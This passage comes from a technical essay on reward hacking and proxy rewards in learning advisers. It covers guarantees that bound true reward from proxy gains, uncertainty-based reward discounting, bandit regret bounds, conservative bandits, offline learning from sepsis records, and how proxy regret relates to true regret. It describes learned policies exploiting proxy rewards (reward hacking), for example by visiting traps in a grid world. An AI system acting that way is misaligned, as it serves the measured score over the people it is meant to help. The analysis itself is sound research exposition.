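| $\chi^2$ | 1 | 2 | 2.78 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 bound | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2026 bound | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.24 |

They look different because they split the rewards differently. With both rewards in standard units, the true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes exactly $rg$. The change in policy can be treated as a vector of length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along the proxy has length $g$, so by Pythagoras the perpendicular component has length $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$. In the worst case, all the perpendicular movement lowers the remainder.

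The 2025 bound is derived by writing the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus an error, then dividing by $r$ to solve for the true reward, which gives the factor $1/r$. This bound is looser because it allows the whole arrow to lie along the error. With $\chi^2=1$ and $g=1$, the arrow points straight along the proxy and has no sideways component, so the true reward must rise by 0.8 standard deviations.

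Both bounds cross zero at $g=\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The 2026 bound therefore doesn't certify any policy that the 2025 bound would reject, but it guarantees a larger improvement for the policies that pass. It also changes the training objective, so the two methods can produce different policies.

The early-stopping rule is closely related. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and if $r=\cos\theta$, then $\sqrt{1-r^2}=\sin\theta$. Both require the proxy gain to be at least $\sin\theta$ times the distance moved. They measure distance differently, and a move into rarely visited states counts as longer under $\chi^2$.

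Liu and colleagues repeated the insulin experiment. On the simulator's true reward, the baseline scored −79.7 thousand, the 2025 method −49.7 thousand and the new method −48.2 thousand, so the two methods performed similarly. In the worst case, the new method did much better than the 2025 method, scoring −1.7 against −27.5, but both fell below the baseline, which scores zero on that scale. Both policies improved the patient's health in the simulator, but neither was guaranteed to do so. In the other four tasks, every trained policy also had a negative general worst-case score.

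A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. With the proxy's features, the variant's worst case was positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the guarantee held only if the proxy included every feature of the true reward.

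The method also depends on the correlation that the designer assumes. On the insulin task, the true reward in thousands was:

| Assumed correlation | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −51.7 | −33.3 | −48.2 |

With assumed correlations of 0.6 or less, the trained policies did worse than the baseline's −79.7. A lower value should have been more cautious, since it allows for more possible true rewards and so gives more reason to stay near the baseline. In theory, the program could have matched the baseline by copying it. Training evidently didn't find the policy the theory describes, perhaps because it has to estimate the distance from the baseline.

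Both methods make that estimate with a second model, trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the baseline's. Liu and colleagues found that the original 2025 version trained this model too little, so its policies still visited some states and actions that the baseline never did. They trained the model for longer, but on the insulin task they still couldn't tell whether the policies stayed within the baseline's range of states and actions or the model was missing rare events.

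### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

The methods so far treat unfamiliar behaviour as a warning sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement instead. Several models estimate the value of each action, and several people rate its reward. With the settings in the main experiments, the program picks the action with the highest

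$$\frac{\hat q}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where $\hat q$ is the models' average estimate, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of their estimates and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the people's ratings. An action with an estimated value of 8 and two spreads of 1 scores 2.7. An action with an estimated value of 4 and two spreads of 0.1 scores 3.3, so the program prefers it.

When values are negative, the formula raises the score of uncertain estimates instead of lowering it. A definite loss of 3 scores −3, but an estimated loss of 10 with spreads adding up to 4 scores −2, so it ranks higher. Singha's proofs that the score behaves sensibly assume values of at least zero. That assumption can fail, as in the insulin task, where the true rewards were all negative. A designer could shift all values to make them positive.

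Singha tested the method on a grid with traps, which are squares that give a high proxy reward but reduce the true one. In the largest version, the program visited traps 274 times over the last 100 rounds, 93.6% fewer than the roughly 4,290 visits by a standard learner. In a separate comparison, its true return was −4.0 against −19.8.

This is weak evidence. The human raters were simulated, and the appendix sets one rater's noise at 1.0 in the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the raters' disagreement marked the traps. The figures also don't quite agree. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the return the program observed and the true return, but gives the two returns as 9.1 and −4.0, which are 13.1 apart. A true return of −4.0 is also what a program would get by wandering for 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, without reaching the goal.

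Even with real raters, the method would help only if the raters disagreed where the proxy was wrong. The health score that predicted cost would probably have passed. A hospital can record costs precisely, and several models could have predicted nearly the same costs while all understating the needs of Black patients.

### Finding the correlation

To use the bounds, a designer has to know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, which requires measuring the true reward at least once. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring it for a sample of states and actions from the baseline, calculating the correlation and using the lower end of its confidence interval.

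Suppose a sample of 30 gives a correlation of 0.8. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. For a policy with $g=1$ and $\chi^2=2$, the 2026 bound is 0.20 if the true correlation is 0.8, but about −0.17 at the lower end of the interval. With a sample of 200, the lower end is 0.74 and the bound there is just above zero. These intervals assume independent observations, and they would be wider for repeated measurements of the same few people, which carry less information.

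The definition is hard to apply to many advisers because it needs a true reward for each state and action. Nobody can say, for example, how much one evening's toothbrushing prompt contributed to a person's dental health ten years later. A team could measure the correlation between its penalised score and brushing quality, since it observes both, but it could not measure how either correlates with dental health. Where true outcomes are hard to obtain but available, a program can also keep collecting them to correct the proxy as it learns.

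Without such a measurement, the designer has to guess. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate correlation, because values around 0.3 to 0.4 gave good robustness in two of their tasks. But on the insulin task, these values left the simulated patient worse off than the baseline did.

### When current practice is poor

A good baseline has to perform reasonably well and try the better options often enough for someone to learn how the proxy behaves there. Suppose that a treatment is right for nearly everyone, and a new policy would give it to 95% of patients. If current practice gives it to half of them, $\chi^2$ is 0.81 and, with a correlation of 0.8, the proxy has to improve by 0.54 standard deviations before the guarantee turns positive. If current practice gives it to only 5%, $\chi^2$ is 17 and the proxy has to improve by about 2.5 standard deviations. The same new policy is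 therefore harder to certify as an improvement when current practice is worse.

If current practice never gives the treatment, no proxy gain is large enough to guarantee an improvement. The same is true of Oralytics if the baseline is no prompts, since even one prompt makes $\chi^2$ infinite. The trial's own randomised prompting would be a more useful baseline. It kept the probability of a prompt between 0.35 and 0.75, so in the bandit model $\chi^2$ can't exceed 3 for any new policy. The guarantee would then cover improvement over the trial's mixture of prompts, but not over having no app.

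A poor baseline also sets a low standard. An adviser that improves on bad care isn't hacking its reward under this definition, even if it stops far short of good care. And since the comparison uses the average true reward, a policy can pass if it helps most patients but makes a smaller group worse off. If current practice neglects that group, a policy that stays close to current practice will tend to neglect them too.

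## What a regret bound says and how it ranks policies

A regret bound limits how much reward an algorithm can lose while learning, from its first decision on, relative to the best policy in its comparison class. The guarantees in the previous section instead compare a finished policy with current practice. Regret is calculated the same way for a true reward and a proxy, but low regret in the wrong reward may be worth little.

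### Two pieces of advice and 10,000 people

Suppose a service gives each of 10,000 people one of two pieces of advice. One helps 60% of those who get it and the other helps 50%, but nobody knows which is which. Each person who gets the worse advice adds 0.1 to the regret, because that is the *gap* in expected benefit between the two.

If the service splits people evenly throughout, 5,000 of them get the worse advice and the regret is 500. It could instead try each piece of advice on 1,000 people and then commit, giving the other 8,000 whichever did better. The testing costs 100, and committing to the worse advice costs another 800. The expected regret is therefore $100+800P$, where $P$ is the chance of committing to the worse one. With $T$ people, a gap of $\Delta$ and $n$ tests of each piece of advice, it is

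$$\Delta\,\big[\,n+(T-2n)\,P\,\big]$$

$P$ falls quickly as $n$ rises. A normal approximation gives these values for the example:

| People who test each piece of advice | 50 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of committing to the worse one | 16% | 7.7% | 0.67% | 0.0003% |
| Expected regret | 160 | 85 | 36 | 100 |

With 1,000 tests of each, the service almost never commits to the wrong advice. Nearly all of its regret comes from testing long after the answer was clear. About 300 tests of each would have been enough, but choosing that number requires knowing the gap. If the gap were 0.02, 300 tests of each would leave a 31% chance of choosing wrongly.

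A service that doesn't know the gap can use the results so far to decide when to stop testing and commit to one option. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* that, for two options with normally distributed rewards and an unknown gap, the best plan of this kind has twice the long-run regret of the best rule that never commits. Once the service has committed, it can't switch if the chosen option performs poorly.

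### Upper confidence bounds

One kind of rule that never commits scores each piece of advice by the highest average benefit it could plausibly have, and gives the advice with the highest score. That score is an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), an idea that Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced in 1985. In UCB1, a simple version from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the score after $t$ people is

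$$\bar x+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average benefit of that advice so far and $n$ is the number of people who have had it. The square root is a margin for error. It shrinks as more people get the advice and grows slowly while the rule neglects it.

Suppose 800 of the first 1,000 people received advice A, with an average benefit of 0.60, and the other 200 received advice B, with an average of 0.50. A scores $0.60+0.13=0.73$ and B scores $0.50+0.26=0.76$. The next person gets B, despite its lower average, because there is still little evidence against it. If B's average stays at 0.50, its score drops below A's after about 60 more people, and the rule returns to A.

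Auer and colleagues' proof limits how often this can happen. UCB1 can choose the worse advice only if at least one of these is true:

- the better advice has had such bad luck that its average is below the truth by more than its margin;
- the worse advice has had such good luck that its average is above the truth by more than its margin;
- the gap is smaller than twice the margin of the worse advice.

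Bad or good luck on that scale is so rare that it adds only a small constant to the total. The last condition can't hold once $8\ln T/\Delta^2$ people have had the worse advice. Each of them costs $\Delta$, so with two options the expected regret is at most

$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta}+\Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\Delta$$

In the example, this bound is 737, which is more than the regret of 500 from an even split. UCB1's actual regret is far lower. Ignoring chance variation, UCB1 keeps the two scores roughly level, and at the end they are level if about 880 people have had the worse advice. The regret is then about 88, which is lower than the regret from testing each piece of advice 1,000 times, and the designers did not have to know the gap.

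### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, the method behind Oralytics, keeps a probability distribution for how good each piece of advice might be. For each new person, it draws one value at random from each distribution, which *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (2023) describes as a virtual sample, and gives the advice with the highest draw. The probability that it gives a piece of advice therefore equals the probability, given the data so far, that this advice is the best.

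Suppose A has helped 60 of 100 people and B has helped 10 of 20. If the program initially treated all success rates as equally likely, B gets the higher draw about 20% of the time. Once A has helped 600 of 1,000 people and B 100 of 200, that falls to about 0.5%. The observed success rates are the same, but the distributions are narrower and barely overlap, so exploration fades without a preset schedule.

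For yes-or-no outcomes, Thompson sampling eventually does as well as any rule can. Lai and Robbins proved that the regret of a rule that works well for every gap must in the long run grow at least as fast as

$$\frac{\Delta}{D}\,\ln T$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how hard it is to tell the two success rates apart. For rates of 50% and 60% it is about 0.0204, so the formula gives 45 for 10,000 people.

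The plan with 300 tests of each had a regret of only 36. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that plan relied on knowing the gap and would do badly with other gaps. The formula also describes only what happens as $T$ grows without limit. Garivier and colleagues point out that some algorithms in published experiments have had less regret than this "lower bound" at ordinary values of $T$.

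### The standard rates

The regret of UCB1 grows with the logarithm of $T$ if the gap is fixed, but the bound is useless when the gap is close to zero. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows how to get a bound that holds for every gap. Pick a small number $\varepsilon$. Options within $\varepsilon$ of the best cost at most $\varepsilon T$ altogether, however often the rule chooses them. Each of the others costs at most about $\ln T/\varepsilon$. With $K$ options, the total is at most about

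$$\varepsilon T+\frac{K\ln T}{\varepsilon}$$

which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The result is about $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. More careful algorithms remove the logarithm, and no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{KT}$ in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The hardest gaps are around $1/\sqrt T$, or 0.01 in the example. Larger gaps are easier to detect, and smaller ones make mistakes cheaper.

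Similar rates exist for advisers that use a context and for those that plan ahead:

| Problem | Regret grows roughly like |
|---|---|
| $K$ options, fixed gaps | $\sum_a \ln T/\Delta_a$ |
| $K$ options, worst case | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Linear contextual bandit | $d\sqrt T$ |
| MDP with few enough states to list | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |

$T$ is the total number of decisions, and $\Delta_a$ is the gap between option $a$ and the best one. The sum covers all options except the best. In a linear contextual bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the person and the advice, and the algorithm has to learn the weights. In the last row, the algorithm makes $H$ decisions for each person, with $S$ possible states, $A$ actions, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each decision. The table omits constants, and the last two rates also omit logarithmic factors.

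If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. With two options ($K = 2$) and 10,000 people ($T = 10{,}000$), $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 141, or 0.014 per person. With a million people it is about 1,414, or 0.0014 per person. If the options' average rewards differed by 0.1, splitting people evenly between them would lose 0.05 per person, however long it ran.

### When the better bound belongs to the worse rule

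Researchers usually rank algorithms by these rates. Slivkins proves a bound of $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$ for testing every option equally and then committing, and about $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for rules that adapt to the results. With two options and 10,000 people, the bounds are 1,226 and 429, leaving out constants. But in the example, the plan with 300 tests of each option had an expected regret of 36, while UCB1 had about 88. The bounds give the opposite ranking because they must hold for any gap, including gaps for which 300 tests of each is a poor choice.

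A regret bound is an upper limit, and the actual regret may be far below it. Auer and colleagues simulated several rules on seven problems, such as choosing between two options with success rates of 55% and 45%. UCB1-tuned, a variant of UCB1 that adjusts the margin to how variable the rewards have been, did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every experiment. They could not prove any bound for it, so choosing between the two by proven bound would have meant picking the one that usually did worse.

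Constants also matter, because trials are small by the standards of this theory. With two options and a gap of 0.1, UCB1's bound drops below the regret of an even split only after about 15,400 decisions, more than the Oralytics trial's total of about 11,060. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ren and Zhang, 2024) proves bounds for finite $T$ with smaller leading constants, which match the Lai–Robbins limit.

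The MDP rate is no more informative at that size. For the Oralytics trial, with 16 states and two actions, $\sqrt{HSAT}$ is about 7,000, while the largest possible regret is 11,060.

A ranking of rules based on results for very large $T$ can also be wrong for small $T$. In Garivier and colleagues' simulations, with a gap $\Delta$ of 0.2 and a reward variance of 1, a rule that tested and then committed did very well over short runs. It fell behind only when $T\Delta^2$ was much larger than 10, which at this gap means $T$ much larger than 250. In their survey, Gazi and colleagues call worst-case bounds overly conservative for many real applications.

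The bounds still have some use, because a rule with a sublinear bound can't get stuck on bad advice forever, whatever the gap turns out to be, whereas a service that commits after a fixed test can. But the bound is little help in predicting which of two sensible rules will do better for the next few thousand people.

### The best policy may not be in the class

Regret also depends on what the algorithm is compared with. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Policy Advice* (Azar, Lazaric and Brunskill, 2013) studies an algorithm that receives a list of policies, perhaps from experts, and learns which one works best. Its regret against the best policy on the list grows with $\sqrt T$ and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, so the method suits problems too large for an ordinary MDP learner.

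That regret does not include what the program loses because the list is poor. If the best policy on the list earns $\mu^+$ per decision and the best possible policy earns $\mu^*$, the regret against the best possible policy is larger by $T(\mu^*-\mu^+)$. This difference grows in proportion to $T$, and no amount of learning reduces it.

The regrets of two advisers may therefore not be comparable. Suppose one adviser chooses among general leaflets, the best of which earns 0.60 per person, and has a regret of 200 over 10,000 people. A second adviser tailors its advice and could earn at most 0.70 per person, but has a regret of 800 because it has more to learn. The first earns 5,800 in total and the second 6,200, so anybody comparing only their regrets would choose the adviser that earns less.

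The bound for choosing from a list is also loose at this scale. With two policies, 10,000 decisions and 95% confidence, its first term is at least 20,500, although the program can't lose more than 10,000.

### Rare disasters and unlucky groups

The expected regret of 36 in the example is an average over many imagined repeats of the service. In about 149 repeats out of 150, the service picks the better advice and the regret is 30. In the other, it picks the worse advice and gives it to 9,400 more people, and the regret is 970. With 1,000 tests of each, the regret is almost always 100. The first plan is better on average, but someone who has to answer for a single run may prefer the second.

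A *high-probability* bound deals with this by limiting the regret in all but a small share of runs. Kitagawa and Rowley (2024), in *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning*, prove such a bound for a planner who assigns treatments to people one after another, assuming everyone complies. They chose it because, in the family of algorithms they use, average regret can hide a thick tail of very bad runs. Their bound grows like $\sqrt{TD\ln T}$, where $D$ measures how complicated the permitted assignment rules are.

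Kitagawa and Rowley also simulated their algorithm on data modelled on the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, a US experiment with job training. The gain in welfare was limited, which they attribute to how much the effect of training varied from person to person. In another simulation, they changed only the variation around the average effects, and both the typical result and its spread changed, a dependence that a rate such as $\sqrt{TD\ln T}$ doesn't show.

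Total regret also doesn't show who gets the worse advice while the service learns. If a plan tests first and commits later, nearly all the regret falls on early arrivals, and later arrivals benefit. Small groups can fare worse still. Suppose the 10,000 people consist of a group of 9,000 and a group of 1,000 who respond differently, so the service has to learn about each separately. If it needs 300 tests of each piece of advice per group, 3.3% of the large group and 30% of the small one get the worse advice during testing, though both groups add the same amount to total regret.

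Even after learning, the policy with the highest average outcome can harm some people. In *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, Fan, Qi and Xu (2026) describe a diabetes drug that greatly helps the low-risk majority but harms people at high risk. If the policy can't separate the two groups well enough, maximising the average may mean giving the drug to both. They propose instead maximising the average outcome of the worst-off share $\alpha$ of people. In the same job-training data, they found that policies designed to maximise the average for everyone, or for the bottom 80%, could cause substantial losses for the bottom 25%.

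### Keeping above the standard of care

A regret bound allows an algorithm to do worse than current practice for a while, provided it makes up for it later. In 2016 Yifan Wu, Roshan Shariff, Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári proposed *conservative bandits*, which have to keep the running total close to the baseline's at all times. If the baseline earns $\mu_0$ per person and $\mu(a_s)$ is the expected reward of the advice given to person $s$, the requirement is

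$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t\qquad\text{for every } t$$

where $\alpha$ is the shortfall that the designers will tolerate. With $\alpha=0.1$, the total must never fall below 90% of what current practice would have earned by then.

The algorithm finds the advice with the highest upper confidence bound, as usual. Before giving it, the algorithm checks whether the total would still meet the requirement if every piece of new advice were only as good as its *lower* confidence bound. If not, it gives the person the baseline advice. Each person given the baseline adds a little slack, which experiments may use up.

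Suppose that current advice helps 50% of people and that the designers know this. A new piece of advice would help 60%. At first the new advice might be worth nothing, so with a 10% tolerance each early experiment could use up 0.45 of slack. Each person on the old advice adds only 0.05, so nine people have to get the old advice for every one who tries the new. As results come in, the lower confidence bound rises and the restriction eases. Using Slivkins's margin of $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ and assuming that results match the true averages, the cost for 10,000 people is:

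| Tolerated shortfall, $\alpha$ | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who get the old advice first | 614 | 1,474 | 8,772 |
| Regret from the restriction | 61 | 147 | 877 |

An unrestricted UCB rule would have given everyone the new advice and had no regret. With a 1% tolerance, the restriction prevents most of the possible gain. In general, Wu and colleagues prove that the restriction adds a term of about $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ to the usual $\sqrt{KT}$ regret bound, ignoring logarithms, and that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this kind. The added term hardly grows with $T$, so it matters less for a large service than for a small trial.

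This approach suits medicine because there is usually a standard of care, and its results are often known from long experience. Doctors would find it hard to justify a program that gives patients worse treatment than they would otherwise have had, even if later patients gained more. An ethics committee can also discuss a tolerance of 5%, unlike a rate of $\sqrt{KT}$.

The guarantee applies to the running total of reward, not to each patient individually. If earlier patients do well, the algorithm can try a risky experiment on the next one and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, and only for the reward that the algorithm measures.

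### Learning from records with pessimism

A UCB rule can be optimistic about uncertain options because it tries them and soon corrects any estimate that was too high. A program that learns only from past records can't make that correction, so it needs to be pessimistic about uncertain options.

Suppose a hospital has records of three treatments for the same condition. With the margins below, there is a 5% chance that at least one of the three true survival rates lies outside its range.

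| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 9,000 | 60% | 2 points | 58% |
| Alternative | 950 | 66% | 5 points | 61% |
| Rare | 5 | 80% | 69 points | 11% |

A program that ranks treatments by their average results recommends the rare treatment based on five patients. A *pessimistic* program instead picks the treatment with the highest lower bound. *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* applies the same principle when an algorithm stops testing and has to commit to one option.

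The guarantee follows in one line. Let $\mu$ be a treatment's true average, $\bar x$ its average in the records and $b$ its margin. If $\hat a$ is the treatment the program picks and $a^*$ is the best one, then as long as the margins hold,

$$\mu(\hat a)\;\ge\;\bar x(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\bar x(a^*)-b(a^*)\;\ge\;\mu(a^*)-2\,b(a^*)$$

The middle step holds because the program picked the treatment with the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the *best* treatment, however poorly the records cover the others. The program loses at most 10 percentage points of survival if the alternative is best, but if the rare treatment is best the limit is 138 points, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 100.

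In an MDP the same reasoning applies to sequences of decisions. With $N$ recorded decisions, rewards between 0 and 1, and discount factor $\gamma$, the loss in return is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,N}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, and given enough data. Coverage enters through $C^*$, which uses the same ratios as $\chi^2$ in the previous section: how often the best policy would be in each state and take each action, divided by how often this happens in the records. $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. If it is 10, the program needs ten times as much data as with perfect coverage. Like $\chi^2$, it is infinite if the best policy does something that the records never contain.

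The learned policy can also be compared with policies other than the best one. For current practice, the ratio is 1 because current practice produced the records. Pessimistic learning therefore gives its strongest assurance against doing much worse than the clinicians did, and a weaker one about finding the best treatment.

### Judging a policy that nobody has used

A hospital would also want to estimate what a new policy would achieve before anyone follows it. The usual method of off-policy evaluation is *importance weighting*, which counts some records more heavily to make up for actions that the old policy took too seldom. For $N$ patients, the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is

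$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward of patient $i$, and $s_{i,t}$ and $a_{i,t}$ are the state and action at decision $t$. The fraction compares how likely the new policy and the old policy $\pi_b$ are to take the recorded action.

Suppose an app sent prompts with a probability of 0.4 and a new policy would always send them. Each occasion with a prompt then counts 2.5 times and each occasion without one counts zero. The estimate is right on average, provided that the probabilities are correct and the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Thompson sampling's random choices allow this reweighting, which is an advantage over UCB1, since UCB1 always makes the same choice given the same history.

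Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If the old policy took the recommended action half the time, only one record in 1,024 agrees with the new policy on all ten of ten decisions, and that record gets a weight of 1,024. A few patients can then determine the result. Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias.

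They also report an *effective sample size*, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 900 of 1,000 patients have a weight of zero, 99 have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

In a trial that randomises its actions, the probability of each action is known exactly. In hospital records, analysts have to estimate these probabilities from what doctors did, and doctors act on information that the records omit. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points, from 60% to 50% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones. As a result, 42% of treated patients die, compared with 28% of untreated patients. If the records don't show severity, the drug appears to raise the risk of death, and more data of the same kind won't correct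 the error.

### Treating sepsis from old records

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and it kills many patients. Doctors treat low blood pressure in sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. It is uncertain how much of each to give and when, so sepsis has become a popular test for learning from records.

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published a program called the AI Clinician. They trained it on records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one US teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other US hospitals. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. Every four hours, the program could recommend one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

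The reward came at the end of the record and was +100 for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died, which in the training data meant death within 90 days. Few proxies in medicine are so close to what patients care about, and nobody can improve the number by redefining it. But a survivor with lasting organ damage scores the same as one who recovers fully. The reward also comes only once per patient, so the program has to infer from a single number which of many doses made the difference, even though the patient may have died of something else.

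Komorowski and colleagues built 500 candidate policies and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value, which is a form of pessimism. They then used importance weighting to estimate that this policy had a higher value than the clinicians' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

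The matching result is weak evidence, as is any comparison between people who follow advice and people who don't. A policy that never recommended vasopressors would mainly match the treatment of patients who were well enough to do without them, and few of those patients would die.

The estimated value can rest on very few patients. With a decision every four hours, three days of treatment involve 18 decisions. If clinicians had chosen the recommended dose half the time, about one patient in 262,000 would have received it at every decision, and neither database is large enough to expect even one such patient. Real agreement varies a lot between patient states, so this is only a rough indication of how fast the evidence can run out. In guidelines published in 2019, Omer Gottesman and colleagues urged readers of such studies to ask whether the program had all the information that the doctors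 acted on, how many patients inform the estimate, and whether the policy would behave sensibly with future patients.

In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician that examined the treatment it suggested for individual patients, which averages over thousands of admissions can hide. Komorowski's team responded to the discussion of their work with a longer account of their methods. This account can clear up misunderstandings about what the program does, but it can't supply the missing information on why doctors chose the doses they did.

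Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. In a study published in 2025, Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a program on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide, hour by hour, whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined short-term measures with survival. The team then tested the program on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

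In those records, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, and the rule would have given it to 87%. The rule would also have started it earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Using importance weighting, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients whose treatment resembled the rule's recommendation had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital.

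A single yes-or-no decision is easier to learn from records than 25 combinations of doses, and the result held up across several datasets. Coverage is still a concern, because for at least 56% of patients the rule recommended a drug they never received. The comparison also assumes that the records contain every important reason why doctors did or did not start vasopressin.

Both teams evaluated their policies only on records, not by treating patients. Randomised trials of vasopressin give some reason for caution. In the VASST trial of 2008, 35.4% of patients who got vasopressin died within 28 days, against 39.3% of those who got norepinephrine, a difference that could easily be chance. In the VANISH trial of 2016, which started vasopressin early, 30.9% of patients who got it died, against 27.5% of those who got norepinephrine, again without a clear difference. These trials tested the drug,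 not a rule for when to start it, so a well-timed start could still help. To find out, researchers would have to randomise patients or hospitals to either the learned rule or usual care.

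## Regret when the measured reward is not the true one

The sepsis programs in the previous section learned from survival, which is close to what patients want. Most advisers have to learn from a proxy, so a regret bound limits only their regret under that proxy. How tightly it also limits true regret depends on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

### From proxy regret to true regret

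Let $\mu(a)$ be the average true reward of advice $a$ and $\tilde\mu(a)$ its average proxy reward, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $a^*$ is the advice with the highest true reward and person $t$ gets advice $a_t$, the true loss on that person is

$$\mu(a^*)-\mu(a_t)\;\le\;\big[\tilde\mu(a^*)+\varepsilon\big]-\big[\tilde\mu(a_t)-\varepsilon\big]\;\le\;\Big[\max_a\tilde\mu(a)-\tilde\mu(a_t)\Big]+2\varepsilon$$

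One $\varepsilon$ allows for a proxy that underrates the best advice, and the other for a proxy that overrates the advice the person got. Adding up over $T$ people gives

$$\text{true regret}\;\le\;\text{proxy regret}+2\varepsilon T$$

The same inequality holds in an MDP if $T$ counts every decision and the error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state.

A good learning algorithm keeps the first term to roughly $\sqrt{KT}$, but the second term grows by $2\varepsilon$ with every person advised. With two options, the second term overtakes $\sqrt{KT}$ after about 140 people if $\varepsilon$ is 0.06, and after 5,000 if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. From then on, a faster learning algorithm can reduce only the smaller term.

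The second term is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be zero. For example, an error that is the same for all advice doesn't change which advice scores best. If every other option is worse than the best one by more than $2\varepsilon$ in true reward, the proxy also ranks the best one first, so a program with low proxy regret mostly gives the right advice. If the gaps are smaller, the proxy may rank a worse option first.

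### A better regret figure and worse advice

Suppose advice A scores 0.56 on the proxy and is worth 0.50 in welfare, while advice B scores 0.54 and is worth 0.60. Three policies for 10,000 people compare as follows:

| Policy | Proxy regret | True regret | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Coin flip | 100 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Always B | 200 | 0 | 6,000 |

The policy with zero proxy regret is the worst adviser of the three, worse than a coin flip. The proxy is off by 0.06 in each direction, so the inequality limits the first policy's true regret to 1,200, not far above the actual 1,000.

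In this example, each person who gets B adds 0.02 to proxy regret and subtracts 0.1 from true regret. True regret is therefore 1,000 minus five times proxy regret for any policy, so a better learning algorithm that lowers proxy regret raises true regret by five times the reduction.

More proxy data can't reveal the problem. A second population could have the same proxy scores, but with A worth 0.60 and B worth 0.50. A program that receives only proxy scores would get the same data in both populations and behave the same way. Whatever share of people get A, the true regrets in the two populations add up to 1,000, so at least one of them is 500 or more. The coin flip achieves 500 in both. To do better, the program needs either some true outcomes or reliable knowledge of how the proxy relates to them.

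### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

Knowledge of that kind is what people rely on when they use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that predicts a later result. The strongest version of the assumption is that the surrogate carries all of the action's effect. Once the surrogate $S$ is known, the action $a$ makes no further difference to the outcome $Y$, so

$$\Pr(Y\mid a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(Y\mid S=s)\,\Pr(S=s\mid a)$$

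The program can learn the first factor from old cases, because that factor is the same for every action. It can learn the second quickly, because the surrogate arrives early.

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks people will finish within 90 days. A day after the sale, the shop knows how far the buyer has read. Suppose, using invented percentages, that across past books 60% of buyers who reach a third of the book on the first day finish it, against 10% of the others. If 40% of buyers get that far in a new book, the predicted share who will finish it is 30% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%).

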